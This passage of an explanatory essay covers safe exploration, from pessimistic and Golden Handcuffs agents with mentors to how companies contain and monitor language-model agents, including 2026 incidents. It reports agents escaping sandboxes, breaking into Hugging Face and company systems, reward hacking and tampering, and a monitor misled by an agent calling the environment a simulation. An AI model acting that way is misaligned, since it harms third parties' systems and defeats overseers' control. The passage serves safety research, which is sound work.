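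It also defers to the mentor at other times, because a pessimistic agent would otherwise never discover anything better than what it already does. At each step it randomly draws one hypothesis about the environment and one about the mentor, according to their weights, and calculates the value of following that mentor in that environment. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Suppose the robot's worst-case value is 0.5 and the value of following the mentor is 0.8. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the robot has a 15% chance of deferring.

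Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability that it queries the mentor goes to zero. They give no rate for either, so a designer can't use these results to calculate how much supervision the agent will need. The comparison also starts from wherever the agent has ended up, even if that is a trap, so protection against traps has to come from a separate safety theorem.

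### Events that have never happened before

The safety theorem covers any event that a program with limited running time and memory could recognise from the agent's history. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent will probably never cause such an event unless the mentor has already caused it while acting for the agent.

The proof uses a doomed twin of the true environment. The twin is identical to the real one until the event happens, and from then on it gives a reward of zero forever. Nothing the agent observes before the event can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights never changes. As long as the twin is among the hypotheses the agent has kept, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore takes another action or defers. If $w_E$ is the twin's weight at the start, the probability that this protection holds for the agent's whole lifetime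 is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

If the twin starts with a weight of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the truth and its twin gain weight. If the twin's weight rises to 1%, a $\beta$ of 99.99% is enough.

The designer never has to describe the event. This is an advantage over cost signals and shields, which protect only against harms that people thought to specify. Cohen and Hutter also see an advantage over relying on a person who watches and steps in. Such a person may not recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

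Even a very pessimistic agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. However high $\beta$ is, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. But it probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can recognise such actions quickly enough.

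A common alternative is to penalise an agent for straying from a trusted policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this safeguard can fail when the trusted policy is only a Bayesian prediction.

### Golden Handcuffs

The Golden Handcuffs agent, a design from April 2026, weighs all its hypotheses by their probability rather than planning for the worst one. It is cautious because some of those hypotheses predict rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number, even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent used to high rewards therefore stands to lose far more than it could gain by trying something new.

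Suppose $L$ is 999 and familiar behaviour is worth 0.8. A new action could be worth at most 1. If it carries a probability $q$ of leading to a reward of $-999$ forever, its value is at most

$$(1-q)\times 1-999\,q=1-1{,}000\,q$$

This is below 0.8 if $q$ is more than 0.02%, so the agent stays with what it knows.

The agent hands control to a mentor if even the best available policy has a predicted value of $-1$ or less. With $L=999$, it always does so when every available policy has at least a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster. Real values are never negative, so a prediction of $-1$ means that the imagined disasters have gained substantial weight.

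The agent also hands over at random, so that it can learn what a mentor's behaviour leads to. At step $t$, if the agent is in control, a mentor period begins with probability $t^{-1/3}$. It lasts

$$\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$$

steps. There can be several mentors, and the proofs compare the agent with the best of them. The number of steps on which that mentor would do better than the agent by some fixed amount $\epsilon$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ over $T$ steps. The share of such steps therefore goes to zero. This comparison too starts from wherever the agent has ended up.

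### How long the mentor has to work

The share of steps taken up by random mentor periods also goes to zero, but slowly under the published schedule. The table gives the mentor's load from these periods at four points in a run with a discount factor of 0.99, excluding handovers made for safety.

| Step | Average wait between mentor periods | Length of a mentor period | Share of steps in which the mentor acts |
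|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10 | 115 | 92% |
| 1 million | 100 | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 461 | 4% |

The mentor acts in about three quarters of the first million steps. At one step per second, the mentor would work about 200 hours in under 12 days. The mentor's share of steps would fall to 26% after 32 years and to 4% after about 32,000 years.

The periods have to be this long to show what a mentor's behaviour leads to. At step one million, a period covers about 90% of the discounted future reward. The designer could make the periods rarer, but halving their frequency would quadruple the largest term in the performance bound. That bound is already very weak. With $L=999$, a single mentor and a starting weight of one in a million for the true environment, it rules out no level of performance until about $10^{23}$ steps.

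If the mentor is a cautious program, such as SOOPER's fallback policy, these hours take no human time. The figures matter when the mentor is a person. *Learning When Not to Learn* notes more generally that a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale.

### The price of ruling out one more event

The safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs covers events that a short program can recognise. Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that detects the event in the agent's history. If

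$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K+C}$$

for a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on the event, the agent never causes the event until one of its mentors has. Very new kinds of history give weight to hypotheses in which everything goes wrong from that point on, and the shorter the program that picks out the event, the more weight those hypotheses have.

Each additional bit in an event's description doubles the required $L$. If we ignore $C$, an event that takes 20 bits to describe requires an $L$ of about one million, and one that takes 100 bits requires about $10^{30}$. A plain description of a robot injuring a bystander would probably take far more than 100 bits.

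A larger $L$ also means more supervision. The expected number of steps on which the agent hands over for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where $w$ is the starting weight of the true environment. This limit doesn't grow with the length of the run. But with $\gamma=0.99$ and $w$ at one in a million, it is about 1.4 million steps for $L=999$ and about 1.4 billion for the 20-bit event. Each further bit doubles the limit.

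### If the premises fail

All three designs assume that the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true one. This assumption is most likely to fail for Kosoy's finite list. If no hypothesis on the list includes a wet landing, they may all predict that crossing is safe, and the robot crosses without asking. The agent measures only disagreement among the hypotheses it has, so it gets no warning.

An infinite list of hypotheses solves that problem, but no program can carry out the calculations that Golden Handcuffs requires. Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only for very simple classes of hypotheses, although they hope that workable approximations will still be cautious. Any approximation has to leave out some hypotheses, and the proofs don't cover an agent that leaves out the doomed twin.

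The proofs also need a mentor who never makes the fatal mistake. Suppose the mentor, out of tiredness, crosses the wet landing once in a thousand visits and happens not to slip. Under the robot's wet hypothesis, the mentor never crosses, so a single crossing removes that hypothesis from the list. The robot may then cross on every trip, which is worse than crossing as rarely as the mentor does.

As with SOOPER's fallback policy, a mentor who is safe when acting alone may not be safe when taking over in a situation the agent's earlier actions created. Golden Handcuffs leaves open how often a mentor could still avoid the bad event in such cases. It also warns that the agent might build a successor without the same restriction, and a mentor who takes over from the original agent could be powerless to stop that successor.

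The two theorems about unprecedented events give no such protection against harm that has happened before. Once a mentor has knocked a visitor over, the agent can no longer be relied on to avoid doing the same. With Golden Handcuffs, a sufficiently large $L$ also covers some repetitions, but the protection eventually ends. The event must also be recognisable from the agent's own actions and observations. If a robot's sensors never register a slow leak of cleaning fluid, no program could detect the damage from the robot's record.

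The same caution also blocks good events, because Golden Handcuffs does not distinguish harmful novelty from useful novelty. A result that no mentor could achieve may therefore stay out of the agent's reach too. More capable or more adventurous mentors would let the agent do more, but someone would first have to show that those mentors are safe.

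## Language-model agents that explore with real tools

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the commands it writes and shows it the results. The agent may have a web browser, a computer to run code on, and accounts for email or cloud storage. Nobody can list all the states of such a system, which designing a shield requires, or write down every hypothesis about it, which Kosoy's proof requires. Instead, companies that train and use these agents limit what an agent can reach and review what it does.

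### How a language model explores

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each task, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes the actions from high-scoring ones more likely. Agents also explore after training. For example, an agent repairing a program on an unfamiliar computer opens folders and runs commands to find out what is there.

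If the agent works in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, engineers can delete the sandbox afterwards and start a fresh one, but they can't reset another company's server or take back an email the agent has sent.

Exploring agents can also find ways to get a high score without doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available models misbehaved as much. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to its real incidents, though it doesn't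 consider them the only cause.

### Boundaries on systems and permissions

The safety constraint for such an agent is usually a boundary on which systems it may reach and what it may do there. A sandbox enforces this boundary without anyone watching. Like a shield, it protects only if its designers got the details right.

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems belonged to the exercise.

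Anthropic now asks outside testers to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, but an agent that believes the false statement may conclude that the websites it can see are part of a simulation. Testers should also check that every task can be solved within the boundary, because an agent that can't find a solution there will often look outside it.

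OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that companies should currently train their most advanced models without any live internet access. But many useful tasks require a connection, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that each new capability requires more work on the sandbox. Safety also depends more on supervision when the sandbox allows an agent more access.

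### Fifteen thousand reviewers

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once, each agent proposes one consequential action a minute, and a person needs 30 seconds to review it. The number of people reviewing at every moment is then

$$30{,}000\ \text{agents}\times 1\ \text{action per minute}\times 0.5\ \text{minutes}=15{,}000$$

Covering every hour of the week would take about 63,000 employees working 40 hours each. Anthropic reports that traditional approaches to access and monitoring are no longer adequate for its own use of autonomous agents.

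### How carefully people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

The share of dangerous commands that users stop is a better measure of their attention than their overall approval rate, because a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of commands if only one in a thousand were dangerous. In an Anthropic test reported by the software blog Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

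Attention therefore seems to fall, as it did for Mackworth's observers, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even at the start. Another reason may be that a single command shows too little of what the agent is doing. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but approve commands by reflex. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

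Experienced users tend to stop approving individual steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises a study of millions of interactions in which these users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often. According to notes on the same study at jc-aiwiki, the use of automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, and the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. Supervising by interruption is closer to human gating, so it protects only while someone is watching.

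### What automated review misses

In *auto mode*, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. It stopped 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline during a session. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. If the agent keeps attempting actions that the classifier blocks, the user eventually gets a permission request.

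Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product, and the miss rate depends heavily on which actions are tested. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites earlier Anthropic figures showing that the classifier wrongly stopped 0.4% of real actions and missed 17% of real actions that overstepped the agent's task. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, used tasks with a clear goal but unclear limits, such as deleting old test data without specifying which data counts as old. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the miss rate across the test's 128 scenarios was 81%, partly because the classifier didn't check some of the agent's file edits. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous cases, so 81% isn't a typical rate, but instructions are often ambiguous in practice.

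We can apply these rates to the 30,000 agents. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the agents attempt three dangerous actions a minute, or 4,320 a day. The table assumes that people check everything the classifier stops and always judge it correctly.

| Method of review | People reviewing at every moment | Dangerous actions missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| People review everything and catch 13.6% | 15,000 | 3,730 |
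| Classifier misses 17% | about 60 | 730 |
| Classifier misses 81% | about 60 | 3,500 |

The classifier reduces the human work by a factor of about 250, and in this example it misses fewer dangerous actions than people do, even at its highest measured miss rate. But 730 missed actions a day would be intolerable if each one could cause a catastrophe. It is also optimistic to assume that human judgements are correct. In Anthropic's training, automated monitors flagged flawed tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some flags as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer.

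A reviewer that reads the agent's reasoning can also repeat its mistakes. When Anthropic tested several monitors on its past incidents, its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that most concerned Anthropic, which involved Claude Mythos 5, because the agent kept stating that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Separate copies of the model that saw each result without the earlier reasoning were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Automated reviewers, like Schlicker and colleagues' physicians, may therefore do better if they judge the evidence before they read the agent's explanation.

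### Sampled audits

A company can also review a random sample of what its agents have done. OpenAI's monitoring begins with *activation probes*, small classifiers that check the model's internal activity for warning signs and pass suspicious cases to more thorough reviewers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of what the probes don't flag. For its most advanced training runs, OpenAI skips the probes and sends activity straight to the next reviewer.

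A dangerous action that the probes miss has a 5% chance of being in the sample. If such actions are sampled independently, 59 must occur for a 95% chance that the sample contains at least one. Sampling can therefore reveal a recurring problem, but it is a poor way to prevent a single catastrophe.

Anthropic's audits show how easily a search can miss incidents. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of security exercises and found three incidents. It later discovered that the scan had left out some records, and found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million records. A first check selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further cases of similar severity. A person spending 30 seconds on each of those would have needed more than 76,000 hours.

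### Agents that should have stopped

An agent that recognises when to stop or ask needs less outside review. According to ai-agent-economy, in *Claude Code Auto Mode*, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. That is encouraging, but the frequency doesn't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

Anthropic tested this more directly by recreating one of its incidents as a simulated task that could not be solved within the permitted boundary. A safe agent would have stopped and reported the problem. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell what they would do on a real system.

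The incidents themselves involved several different failures to stop or ask:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, and almost never checked. When researchers reran the situation with hints that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. In most reruns, though, it continued.
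- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, had no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems.

A gating rule would not have helped in the last case, because the agent had nobody to call.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox during a security evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI published a report on the incident on 26 August. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news summary of the report, the agents coordinated their work, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for the platform.

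The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said the events did not affect customer data. The company had not turned on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in these evaluations, so both the boundary and the supervision had failed.

Anthropic began to review its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found the incidents described above. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a security test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Those safeguards were also off in Anthropic's four incidents, so neither the institute's case nor Anthropic's incidents show how often ordinary users would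 see such behaviour.

The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, criticised Anthropic in a letter because the company's earliest known incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. It argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The fourth incident strengthens this criticism, since it happened in January and Anthropic found it only in August.

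### Pausing when both safeguards are in doubt

A company can let an agent explore if the boundary will hold, or if someone will notice a violation in time to stop it. Suppose the boundary fails in one run in 1,000 and supervision misses 11% of the failures. The chance of a missed failure is $0.001\times 0.11=0.011\%$ per run, and the chance of at least one over 10,000 runs is about 67%. This calculation treats the two failures as independent, though an agent capable enough to get past the sandbox may be more likely to mislead the monitor. If a company doesn't know either rate, or has just learned that both are worse than it thought, it can pause and not run the agent, which is the same choice as abstaining in the 100-situation example, applied to a whole training programme.

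OpenAI paused the use or training of its models several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had suspended internal use of a model built for long tasks, after failures that its existing tests had not covered. Before restoring limited access, the company added tests based on those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. The pause in September began after a model in training reached the live internet on the 20th.

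| Start | Company | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Use of advanced models in research clusters for runs with code execution or internet tools | Until each workload met new controls |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, longer for some |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |

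The figure of 11 days comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access for the models.

A complete pause yields no new data on how a model behaves, so OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models and tested its safeguards on them. This resembles safe-set expansion, except that no known Lipschitz constant limits how much worse a larger model could be.

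A company that pauses also falls behind its competitors. OpenAI cited this when it proposed industry-wide limits in November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under the proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor their models. Not every delay follows an incident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the early training of new models by six weeks and told the press that the decision had nothing to do with incidents.

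### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's August post describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a second version for training, with changes meant to avoid rewarding models for evading it. This risk appeared in the Road Runner agent of Saunders and colleagues, which learned to return to situations in which its Blocker failed.

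Some of Anthropic's measures came before the incidents. In February, after a model started to game its rewards, the company undid three days of training and resumed from a saved copy. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated those only after repairing them. Engineers had been producing new tasks faster than the review system could check them, just as agents can act faster than reviewers can check their actions.

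### Safety cases for training runs

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release.

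OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to exploration during learning. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The documentation should cover training against misbehaviour, containment, and monitoring. The fullest account of the procedure is 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site:

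1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause all affected runs.

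OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of everything its agents do, and public reports on serious incidents.

In November it introduced a system to enforce parts of this. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job with agents must have an approved safety case and permission from a central service called Control Room. If someone orders a job to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose permission.

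Detection and human decisions take much longer than 35 seconds. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a problem, and then gives its teams 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the run. An agent that acts once a minute could take about 60 actions in that hour. In the September incident, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Such a response may be quick enough to stop a long attack, but not to prevent a single irreversible action. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers.

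OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the original agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitors with knowledge of this incident, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* similarly points out that OpenAI has released no independent performance results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it stops jobs or how many stops follow false alarms.

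Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to the broader approach of fixing failures as they appear. He welcomed OpenAI's decision to withdraw its long-running model in July, but warned that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is setting itself up for a later disaster. Tests built from past incidents leave out failures that haven't happened yet. For example, Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and seemed simulated in some ways and real in others.

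A safety case also needs an estimate of what fraction of dangerous actions the monitors miss. OpenAI cannot yet measure this confidently for open-ended real activity, according to IT Brief UK. As with a Blocker, showing that a monitor misses fewer than one dangerous action in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without a miss. Anthropic found only four serious incidents in a search of 481 million records, so nearly all of the tests would have to be simulations. OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.
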